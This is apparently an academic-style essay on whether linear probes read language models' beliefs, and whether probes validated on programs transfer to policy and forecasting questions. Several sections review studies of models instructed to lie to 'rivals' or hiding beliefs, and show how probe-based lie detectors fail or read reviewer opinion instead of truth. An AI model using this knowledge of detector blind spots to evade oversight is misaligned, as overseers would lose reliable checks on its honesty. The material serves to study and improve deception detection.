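Suppose a reviewer judges 100 claims about short programs and gets 98 right. One probe reads the model's belief, and the model is right about all 100. Another probe reads whether the reviewer would accept the claim. The belief probe scores 100 percent against the truth, and the reviewer probe scores 98 percent. These scores are reversed if the probes are graded against the reviewer's judgements, so the probe that doesn't read the model's belief looks better.

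Running the programs would give better labels, but some might still be wrong, perhaps because a test suite misses a bug. If 2 percent of the labels are wrong at random, the belief probe scores about 98 percent and the reviewer probe about 96. With only 100 test claims, a probe that averages 98 percent in the long run will score 96 or less about one time in seven. A researcher with one probe and one score can't tell which kind of probe it is.

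On claims that reviewers judge correctly only 60 percent of the time, the reviewer probe scores 60 percent. The belief probe does as well as the model's knowledge allows, which might be 90 percent. The gap has grown from 2 points to 30, but nobody has the labels to measure it on these claims. The reviewer probe also agrees with the reviewers every time they are wrong, so it would only make them more confident.

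A linear probe is too simple to work out a reviewer's opinion by itself, so it can act as a human simulator only if the model already represents that opinion. A language model quite likely does, because people wrote most of its training text, and what they write depends on what they believe. Chat models are also trained on human ratings, which rewards answers that people approve of. Christiano and colleagues consider a possible neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond", and suggest that researchers might recognise it by its relationships to other neurons.

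If they had to act now, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter's answer indicated tampering. They reason that a faulty reporter will most likely give the answer a person would have given, so an alarming answer deserves attention even if only a few reporters give it. This doesn't help much with ordinary policy questions, such as whether a congestion charge will increase bus ridership, because if two probes give different answers, neither is the alarming one.

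### Properties that coincide with truth

A supposed truth probe might detect other things besides a reviewer's opinion. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. They then trained new probes on data that included the affirmative version of every test statement, along with several hundred labelled negations on another subject, but these also did poorly. A probe that could read the model's belief that the earth orbits the sun should have had little trouble classifying the denial as false.

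These probes read only layers near the end of the model. Bürger and colleagues later showed that training on both affirmative and negated statements can produce a probe that handles negation. Developers can fix the problem this way because negated statements are as easy to label as affirmative ones.

Other properties are much harder to separate from truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's list includes being true and easy to verify online, being commonly believed, and being accepted by the scientific community. To separate truth from scientific acceptance, a researcher would need statements that scientists reject but the researcher knows to be true, which are very rare. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that nobody can exclude all of these properties without adding statements that people can't label reliably, such as the claim that a minimum wage of $15 an hour will increase unemployment.

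### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu's game reproduces this problem on a small scale. The model should report a secret bit truthfully to allies and reverse it for rivals. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, they are always opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. The probe fitted on ally conversations scored 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

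Testing on more conversations with allies can't expose the problem. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu fitted two probes on ally conversations, using a different system prompt (the instructions that set up a chat) for each probe. Both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986.

The probe that scored 1.000 on the lying Gemma model was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled rival conversations. To copy this method, an auditor who suspects a model of lying would need labelled lies, which are hard to get before anyone has caught the model lying.

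That probe may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, so Jayabahu also tried a harder version of the game. The prompt gives the number of items in two queues and a rule for comparing them, and the model has to work out the bit. On a Gemma model with instructions to deceive rivals, a probe trained on this version was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe read the result of a computation. But when Jayabahu applied directions fitted on stated bits to inferred bits in a reward-trained Gemma model, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Perfect performance in the original game therefore didn't show that a probe read truth in general.

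### Role-play and period beliefs

Old errors provide false statements that many people once believed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and other false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. A truth probe should give both kinds low scores, while a probe for the character's opinions should give high scores to the statements the character would have believed.

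Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, the model claimed the character's identity in 98 percent of tests, but its score for period beliefs rose by only 0.05. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, the model stood by its period beliefs only 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true statements that the character would have accepted.

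A longer procedure, Open Character Training, trains the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview. It changed the model's behaviour much more than the probe's reading. After this training, the model defended period beliefs 62 percent of the time, but the probe's score for those beliefs rose by only 0.12. Either the model was playing the character without holding its beliefs, or the probe missed much of the change in what the model believed.

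These results are good evidence that the probe wasn't simply reading the character's opinions, but weaker evidence that it was reading the model's own. Period beliefs scored 0.43 after the ordinary fine-tuning, which implies about 0.38 before it, well above ordinary falsehoods. These beliefs are plausible and appear in many old books, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence.

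They also report that the direction separating period beliefs from other falsehoods is almost at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This adds little evidence because Ying and colleagues found cosines near zero even between probes that transferred almost perfectly to each other's domains.

Sturgeon and colleagues probed Llama on statements it had not written. They placed the statements in the user's side of the conversation, though they report similar results with the statements on the model's side. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead used 8,916 replies that three models had written themselves. For each question, the model gave a true answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one while playing a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

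Most of the eight earlier probes that Von Klinski and colleagues tested separated the true answers from the false ones well. But the true and false answers followed different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

They then built three further tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In the first, the false answer is more likely than the true one. In the second, the character privately believes the false answer. In the third, only the false answer follows the prompt's instruction. The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

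The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against character's belief | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
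| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe: facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the earlier probes nearly always ranked a false answer that followed the prompt above a true answer that didn't. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on examples with prompts instructing the model to answer wrongly, so its perfect scores in the last three columns are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive, because its training data contained none of the characters.

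Other confounds probably remain. With Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

The experiment also can't separate belief from truth. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They discarded every question on which this belief differed from the accepted answer. On the remaining questions, an educated reviewer would nearly always agree with both the model and the facts, so the new probe could be detecting what the model believes, what is true, or what such a reviewer would say.

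A better test would use models known to believe something other than what they say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their written reasoning. Detectors that read activations performed much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the selection process favoured beliefs that showed up there. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

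### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding whether a representation is belief-like. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings are logically consistent, and rewording a statement doesn't change them.
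- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a uniform representation would let people read a model's beliefs in subjects where nobody knows the answers, which is what the argument from checkable domains tries to establish. Anyone who adopts the four standards has to show uniformity before calling a probe's readings beliefs, so they can't use "the probe reads beliefs" as a reason to expect it to work on policy.

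A defender could drop uniformity and say that a model has beliefs but stores them differently in different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. But premise 3 would then be false, because it requires beliefs to have the same readable form everywhere.

They also allow for more complicated kinds of uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers. A method that finds the right layer for each sentence might still be uniform across subjects. To use it on policy, someone would have to know in advance which layer holds the model's beliefs about policy.

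Herrmann and Levinstein would like to know what models believe about claims such as "climate change will cause a global economic recession by 2050," but they exclude these claims from the test set because accuracy can't be tested without labels.

Testing coherence requires no labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add to 1. Similarly, the claim that a congestion charge will cut traffic by at least 5 percent can't be less probable than the claim that it will cut traffic by at least 10 percent. If a probe gives the first claim 0.5 and the second 0.7, either the probe is misreading the model or the model has no coherent belief.

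Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. Burns and colleagues developed a method called contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on coherence alone. If the probe gives a statement the score p and its negation the score q, the penalty is

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for LLaMA 30B could achieve a low penalty while classifying statements as true or false with only 50 to 57 percent accuracy. A human simulator could also achieve a low penalty, because a consistent reviewer rejects the negation of whatever she accepts.

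The formula also shows why the resulting scores aren't the model's degrees of confidence. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a penalty of 0.16, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 have one of only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme scores however unsure the model is. Probes trained on labels don't necessarily give the model's confidence either, because their training favours probabilities that fit the labels, whether or not these match the model's confidence.

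Without labels, a researcher can check uniformity only indirectly, by comparing the readings of probes trained on different subjects. Use is easier to study, because a researcher can change an activation and observe the output without knowing whether the statement is true.

### What an intervention can show

Defenders of probes often appeal to such causal interventions. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true while shifting its activations from the "true" side of a truth direction to the "false" side, or the reverse. If these shifts systematically make the model's answers worse, that is evidence that the model uses the direction, which makes it harder to argue that the probe found information the model ignores.

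It would still be unclear what the direction represents. A model's answer of "True" could depend on its belief, on a prediction of what the user would accept, or on a general tendency to say "True", and changing any of these could change the answer. A model that had learned to please reviewers would choose its answers by predicting their opinions, so a direction for the reviewer's opinion would do very well on this test.

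A direction that is good for reading truth may be bad for controlling the output, and vice versa. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along their general truth direction, the odds of correct answers fell slightly. Campos and colleagues, studying code, found some directions that controlled a model's verdict on a program but revealed little about whether the verdict was correct.

Jayabahu tried to make the lying Gemma model truthful by pushing its activations along the direction that had read the secret bit perfectly, but at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, pushing along that direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers only between 0.37 and 0.52 when the bit was 1. The ally-fitted direction, which predicted the truth less accurately, moved it between 0.16 and 0.93. However, each push was the same on every trial, so it may only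 have made the model more or less likely to answer "1".

An intervention is more informative if the researcher checks its effect on something other than the model's verdict. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", then asking the model what to carry in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using the belief to solve the problem.

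This kind of test might distinguish a direct reporter from a human simulator. In the diamond example, changing the predictor's belief about whether the diamond is in the vault should change its forecast of what a jeweller would find there. Changing its prediction of the guard's opinion should mainly change its forecast of what the guard does. The researcher could run this test without knowing where the diamond is.

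Sturgeon and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test without changing any activations. They asked questions whose answers depended on a period belief. The fine-tuned model reasoned from the belief 35 percent of the time, and the model with the longer character training did so 70 percent of the time.

Herrmann and Levinstein warn that comprehensive tests of use don't yet exist, because nobody understands well how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that affects its output. A researcher can't always predict what changing a belief should do, since true beliefs would help an honest model inform people and a deceptive model mislead them.

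### The case for a general record of truth

The best argument for premise 2 is that a single record of a fact can help a model predict many kinds of text. Timetables, novels and tax forms all contain facts about Paris, and a model that records once that Paris is in France can use that record to predict all of them. Keeping a separate version for every kind of writer would be wasteful. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that tracking the truth may help a model predict words, so it is a mistake to infer from its training goal that it has no beliefs. They compare this to human evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who track the truth in at least some domains.

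Several experiments fit this account. In Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth even when the output didn't. Sturgeon and colleagues' readings barely moved when fine-tuning taught the model to play historical characters. Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe, trained only on facts about cities, translations and chemical elements, worked across 15 characters who believed very different things. These results are hard to explain if the probes were reading what the current speaker would say, so models probably do keep some record that many speakers share.

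That record need not match the truth. If most writers are wrong about something, a model can predict their text better by representing the common view. Representing the truth separately improves its predictions when the facts affect what people write regardless of their opinions, for example when an election result surprises commentators. In geography, the common view is so close to the truth that one record could serve for both. Text about a proposed congestion charge consists mostly of arguments and forecasts, so working out which of them are right would improve a model's predictions much less.

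## How do beliefs about real-world consequences differ from facts about programs?

Even if a probe reads a model's beliefs about programs, trusting it on policy questions requires premise 3, that the model stores its beliefs about real-world consequences in the same form. The premise fails if claims about consequences aren't simply true or false for the model, because a probe trained to separate true from false has no suitable class for them. It also fails if the model represents its view of a claim in some other way, or has no view at all.

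"After this program runs on the input 3, the variable `total` equals 6" is a claim about a program, while "Closing this plant will raise unemployment in the town within two years" is a claim about real-world consequences. The sentences look alike, and the same probe will produce a number for each.

### What would make the plant claim true

The program's text, its input and the rules of the programming language determine the value of `total`. Some programs use random numbers or read the clock, but researchers can exclude those programs.

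Anyone scoring the plant claim first has to decide whether it refers to the number of unemployed people or the unemployment rate. Suppose 1,000 of the town's 20,000 workers are unemployed, a rate of 5 percent. Two years after the closure, 1,000 workers have moved away and 980 of the remaining 19,000 are unemployed. The number has fallen, but the rate has risen to 5.2 percent. A model could predict both changes, and a single true-or-false reading couldn't record both. The scorer also has to decide whether commuters count and whether a rise that lasts only three months is enough.

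"Raise" also implies a comparison with a town where the plant stays open, just as the effect of a congestion charge implies a comparison with a city that never introduced it. That town needs a description too, because if the plant was losing orders, it might have stayed open with only half its staff. Closing it would then eliminate half as many jobs as closing a busy plant.

Waiting two years may not settle the matter, because estimates based on different comparison towns can differ. Suppose the unemployment rate rose by 1 point after the closure, but by 0.4 points in one comparison town and 1.3 in another. The first comparison implies that the closure raised the rate by 0.6 points, and the second implies that it lowered the rate by 0.3. Two careful economists could agree on all three figures and still label the claim differently. Programmers can find out what a program does by running it,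 even when they disagree about what it should do.

Before the closure, the sensible answer is a probability. A company might buy the site and hire some of the workers. If there is a 30 percent chance of a buyer, and the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true with a buyer and an 80 percent chance without one, its overall probability is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

Someone who assigns a claim a probability of 0.62 accepts neither the claim nor its negation. Most truth probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false, so their training never includes such intermediate beliefs.

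### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) object to classifying every statement as either true or false. They define truth relative to K, what a model has learned. A statement φ counts as true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold, as false if P(not φ | K) reaches a second threshold, and otherwise as neither. If both thresholds are 0.9 and a model gives the plant claim a probability of 0.62, the claim is neither true nor false for that model.

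Their probe reads the activation at every token, because they doubt that the last one always carries the relevant information. It learns in three steps:

1. A linear classifier finds the tokens that best separate one class, such as true statements, from everything else.
2. The method then labels each token. A token counts as positive if it has one of the highest scores and comes from the part of the sentence that settles the claim, and as negative otherwise. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" can be positive.
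3. A second linear classifier learns to separate the positive tokens from the negative ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one such probe for "true", one for "false" and one for "neither", then convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They also use conformal prediction to produce a set of possible labels instead of a single one.

One study tested probes on 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. It also included statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned about. For comparison, the study let ordinary binary probes abstain whenever conformal prediction failed to return exactly one of the two labels, but they still confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false. Probes with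 three classes did substantially better, and the one that read every token transferred best between the three subjects.

This is good evidence that a binary probe's confident score doesn't show that the model has a belief, but weaker evidence that a third class would solve the problem for the plant claim. The invented statements contain names that are new to the model, so the "neither" probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar words, whereas plants, towns and unemployment are all familiar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest using facts from after a model's training as more natural examples. *Does It Know?*, which describes an earlier probe with an "uncertain" class, provides such a dataset, drawn from dated facts in news articles.

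A third class also groups together cases that a user would want to distinguish. A model that has estimated the chance of a buyer at 0.62 and one that has made no estimate would both fall in this class, although only the first has a forecast that the town could use.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites, because the cosine between the "true" and "false" directions is above −1. Adding a third class could alone produce that result. If the average activations for the three classes formed an equilateral triangle, the directions from its center to the corners would be 120 degrees apart, giving a cosine of −0.5. The finding does suggest that statements about unknown things lie off the line between true and false, so a probe that measures only position along that line would miss what distinguishes them.

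### Probes trained on human judgements

Many questions about policy call for judgement, and probes can perform well on judgement tasks. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, asked models which of two items, such as two chatbot answers, was better. They completed the prompt once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2", and trained a linear probe on the difference between the two activations. They also tried a version without labels, using the direction along which these differences vary most.

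On a set of chatbot answers, both versions had an F1 score of roughly 0.8, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. The models' written choices scored lower.

The labels in that test were the majority votes of a panel whose members agreed 80 percent of the time. Three other datasets used people's ratings of summaries and stories for qualities such as coherence and surprise. The probes therefore learned to predict what raters would prefer. Maiya and colleagues call the signal the model's "belief" or "judgement", but a probe that only predicted the raters' opinions would score just as well.

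This may not matter much for a quality such as coherence, because there may be no fact about which story is more coherent beyond what readers think. It matters more for the plant claim, because most economists might be wrong about what happens in the town. If a researcher trained a probe on their majority votes, scoring it against those votes would not reveal the error. Ying and colleagues' ethical statements, which covered only behaviour that most people agree about, have the same limitation.

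Maiya and colleagues also used three datasets of common-sense reasoning, where the answers depend less on taste. On Llama 3.1 70B, probes fitted to text quality without labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 at choosing the more sensible ending of a short story. They scored 0.95 on one set of questions about causes and timing and about 0.78 on another. A signal shared by these different tasks could be a general judgement of which answer is right. It could also be the model's prediction of which choice would normally come next, since each prompt ends by naming a choice.

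### Answers that a model assembles when asked

Even if economists agree on what every term of the plant claim means and on a comparison town, the model's belief about the claim may still be hard to find.

A variable in a program has one correct value after each step, and a model often needs that value to predict what the program prints. A model rarely needs to keep an estimate of unemployment in a particular town to predict text. It may work out an answer only when asked, so a probe applied to the statement alone could be run before the model has computed one.

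Models work out even simple arithmetic answers while processing the prompt. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and trained linear probes to read the answer at every layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. Because the correct answers were known, the researchers could find the right place to probe by testing them all. For the plant claim, a poor reading might come from probing the wrong place, and nobody would have labels to correct it.

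Nikankin and colleagues then studied how the model produced the answer. They found individual neurons (single units within a layer) that responded to narrow patterns in the numbers, but no general procedure like the column subtraction children learn. One neuron responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to different patterns, such as the first number being even. Each neuron raised the score of 158 only slightly, but together they made it the most likely answer.

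About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91 percent of them matched a pattern researchers could describe. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and reduced accuracy less on other problems. People devised these categories, and models that split numbers into single digits might work differently.

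The probes read the answer well from layer 16 onwards, so the result doesn't count against probes in general. It suggests that many separate mechanisms can contribute to one readable answer. This helps premise 3, because a model wouldn't need a single theory of economics to represent its conclusions in one format. But a readable answer doesn't show that the model reached it in a way that will work on unusual cases. A model could give the plant claim a high score merely because the words "closing", "plant" and "unemployment" often occur together in reports of job losses.

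Researchers can test for this without knowing what will happen to the town. They can change the plant's workforce from 4,000 people to four, or add that another factory is hiring, and see whether the probe's reading moves in the right direction. If the reading doesn't change, it probably reflects the general topic. A change would show that the details affect the reading, although the model could still weigh them badly.

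### When the ideal belief can be calculated

A forecast of the plant's effects may also include several possible outcomes, each with a probability. Research on belief states provides the best evidence that models can represent such a distribution and that linear probes can read it.

The researchers use hidden Markov models, which generate sequences by moving between states that an observer can't see. One of the simplest prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching partway through doesn't know which of the three comes next, so each has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the observer then sees a 1. It was either the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or a random bit that came out as 1, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer should give a probability of 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If a second 1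 follows, it must be the random bit, so the fixed 0 comes next.

The general rule for updating is

η′ = ηT / (ηT1)

Here η is the belief state before the new symbol, written as a row of probabilities over the hidden states, and η′ is the belief state afterwards. The table T gives the chance, from each state, of printing the symbol just seen and moving to each other state. The 1 is a column of ones, so dividing by ηT1 makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

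In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), small transformers learned to predict sequences from such processes. One process had three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. The ideal beliefs form a fractal within the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the model's 64-number activations to the ideal beliefs and recovered the same fractal. When they fitted the map to shuffled beliefs that no longer matched the inputs, the pattern collapsed towards the centre.

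A second process generated two random bits and then a third that depended on both. Many of its 36 belief states predict the same next symbol but differ about later ones. The model represented these states differently, but no single layer contained the whole arrangement. Shai and colleagues recovered it only by joining the activations from all layers, so an ordinary probe, which reads one layer, would have missed much of what the model represented.

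In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the work to six ordinary open language models. They prompted these with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them new. For each combination of language model and hidden Markov model, linear probes on the best layer accounted for 83 to 99 percent of the variation (R²) in the ideal beliefs. Changing the activations to encode a different belief moved the language models' predictions towards those the new belief implied. A random belief had no such effect.

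High scores of this kind need careful baselines. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a linear map recovered belief states with an R² of at least 0.83 from an untrained network, and at least 0.998 after training. An untrained network still carries traces of recent symbols, which may be enough to estimate the ideal belief. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this. Balcells and colleagues partly address the problem by showing that, for most of their processes, the activations contain more information than recent symbols would explain. They also chose processes that the models predict well, and accept that some other feature might account for the readings.

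Scores fall when the hidden variable is part of ordinary-looking prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write short documents while he pushed its activations along one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The active direction changed to one of its two neighbours about every 20 tokens. Because Jerpelea controlled the process, he could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the current direction at each word.

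He then trained a small model on the documents alone. The best probe reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer and 12.5 percent for guessing. The ideal observer had an unfair advantage because it used exact information about how the first model generated words. But a control model trained on text in which the directions changed in no particular order reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the text's current style, and only about 0.08 came from learning which direction was likely to follow which.

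These experiments answer one objection to premise 3. A linear map can read a belief that is spread over several hypotheses, so the plant claim's need for probabilities doesn't by itself prevent a probe from reading it.

However, training the map required the ideal belief for thousands of positions, which the researchers could calculate because they knew how the sequences arose. Nobody has a complete list of the hidden states of a town's economy or the chances of moving between them. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that calculating ideal beliefs becomes intractable as processes grow. They also expect that models of natural language must compress their beliefs, because an activation has too few dimensions to hold them all. It is unclear which distinctions would survive. A model might still distinguish a plant closure from a plant opening, but not a closure with a likely buyer from one without.

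The theory also concerns beliefs about whatever generates the text. For an article about a plant closure, the useful hidden variables might include whether a union or the company wrote it. A model could track the probabilities of these variables perfectly and still have no estimate of unemployment. In the toy processes, beliefs about the source of the text are also beliefs about the world, because nothing exists besides the process that generates the symbols.

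### Readings that change with context and prompt

A user who wants to know about the plant would probably give the model a long document first, perhaps the company's closure plan. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how earlier sentences affect a truth probe. One example puts the premise "Four children are playing in some water" before the hypothesis "The children are wet". A premise like this should raise the probability the probe gives the hypothesis, and in general it did.

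They then replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, neither of which should matter. To measure the error, they divided the change caused by the irrelevant text by the change caused by the real premise. A score of 0 is ideal, and a score of 1 means that irrelevant text moves the probe as much as the real premise does. Three kinds of probe trained without premises on Llama2-7b had average scores between 0.68 and 1.22. Training with premises lowered them to between 0.41 and 0.79.

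*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports somewhat more favourable results. In most cases, relevant context changed the representation of truth more than random context did, and context generally moved true and false statements further apart.

A model should change its belief about the plant when it reads relevant information, so a shift isn't necessarily an error. With a program, a researcher can add a comment that has no effect on the output and count any change in the probe's reading as a mistake. But people may disagree about what information is relevant to the plant. A paragraph on national interest rates might justify a small change, but nobody can say exactly how large.

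Schouten and colleagues also compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. In the later layers of the instruction-trained version, the probe's reading depended much more on whether the text called the premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. A closure plan that includes the statement "most staff will find work within months" could therefore lower the probe's reading for the plant claim, even if the model would have represented that statement as doubtful on its own.

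A probe also depends on the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. Researchers usually build these probes by taking the average activation for prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average for prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, making 36 pairs, and put the same tasks in all of them.

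Two directions built from the same pair of prompts on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37. Ying and colleagues showed that the cosine alone could mislead, but the scores also changed with the prompt pair. With one pair, scores rose with model size (a correlation of 0.94), and with another they fell (−0.82). In a comparison of four models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variation in scores.

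Noël notes that researchers build truth directions with the same subtraction. He didn't test those directions, and they may be more stable. Facts determine which statements are labeled true or false, whereas the wording of the prompts largely defines "being tested". A direction for expected consequences could resemble either case. If researchers built it from past events with known outcomes, facts would decide the labels. If they built it from prompts such as "this policy will work" and "this policy will fail", it might mostly reflect their choice of words.

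### The reply from ordinary facts

Defenders of premise 3 can reply that the plant claim rests on ordinary facts and familiar causal steps: the plant employs 600 people, closing it ends those jobs, there are few other employers nearby, and people who lose their jobs usually look for new ones. Probes already classify simple facts well, and Maiya and colleagues' results include questions about causes and timing. If the model reaches its view of the plant through such steps, it could represent the conclusion in the same format.

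An experiment by Schouten and colleagues supports this reply. They shifted the activations for a premise along the truth direction, from "true" towards "false", in layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b. The probe's probability for a conclusion that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and its probability for a conclusion that contradicted the premise rose. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model infers one statement from another, at least for school science questions.

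This makes it reasonable to use probes on the facts and simple causal steps behind a policy question, provided that they have passed tests on similar statements. The reply is much weaker for the conclusion, because the effect on unemployment depends on how large each step is. Suppose that, compared with keeping the plant open, the closure has these effects:

| Effect of the closure | Change in the number of unemployed |
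|---|---|
| Jobs lost at the plant | +600 |
| Jobs lost at its suppliers | +150 |
| Workers who retire | −200 |
| Workers who move away | −250 |
| Workers whom other firms hire | −280 |
| Total | +20 |

If other firms hired 310 people instead of 280, the total would be −10 and the claim would be false, measured by the number of people rather than the rate. The general statements behind the table would all still be true: closures eliminate jobs and hurt suppliers, some workers retire or leave, and others find work. A probe could classify all of these statements correctly without helping us determine whether the total is +20 or −10.

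An analyst could probe each step, estimate the sizes from other evidence and add them up. That might improve the forecast, for instance by revealing that the model has low confidence in the company's statement about local vacancies. But the total would be the analyst's forecast, and the model's might differ.

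## Can forecasts that later resolve test decoded beliefs about the world?

Nobody can label the claim about the plant before the closure, and economists may still disagree about it two years later. Many other questions eventually get a clear answer. In June 2025 nobody could look up who would be Ukraine's prime minister on 17 July. On that day parliament confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko, and anyone who had made a forecast could check it against the official record.

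Forecasting questions are harder to check than questions about programs but easier to check than questions about policy. The answer doesn't exist yet when the model gives its forecast, so the model has to form an expectation. After the event, the question resolves, or gets a settled answer, and researchers can score a probe much as they would on code. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, words its questions carefully so that everyone knows in advance which outcomes will count.

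### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance isn't wrong just because it fails to happen. Researchers therefore judge probabilities in groups. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts forecasts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of forecasts that turned out right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of forecasts, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that were right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right forecast and 0 for a wrong one:

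Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model makes five forecasts:

| Confidence | Outcome | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | right | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | wrong | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 0.01 |

The squared distances for the five forecasts add up to 1.35, so the Brier score is 0.27. One of the two forecasts at 0.9 came true, so the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is 0.4. One of the two at 0.4 came true, a gap of 0.1, and the one at 0.1 did not, also a gap of 0.1. Weighting each gap by its share of the forecasts gives an ECE of 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22.

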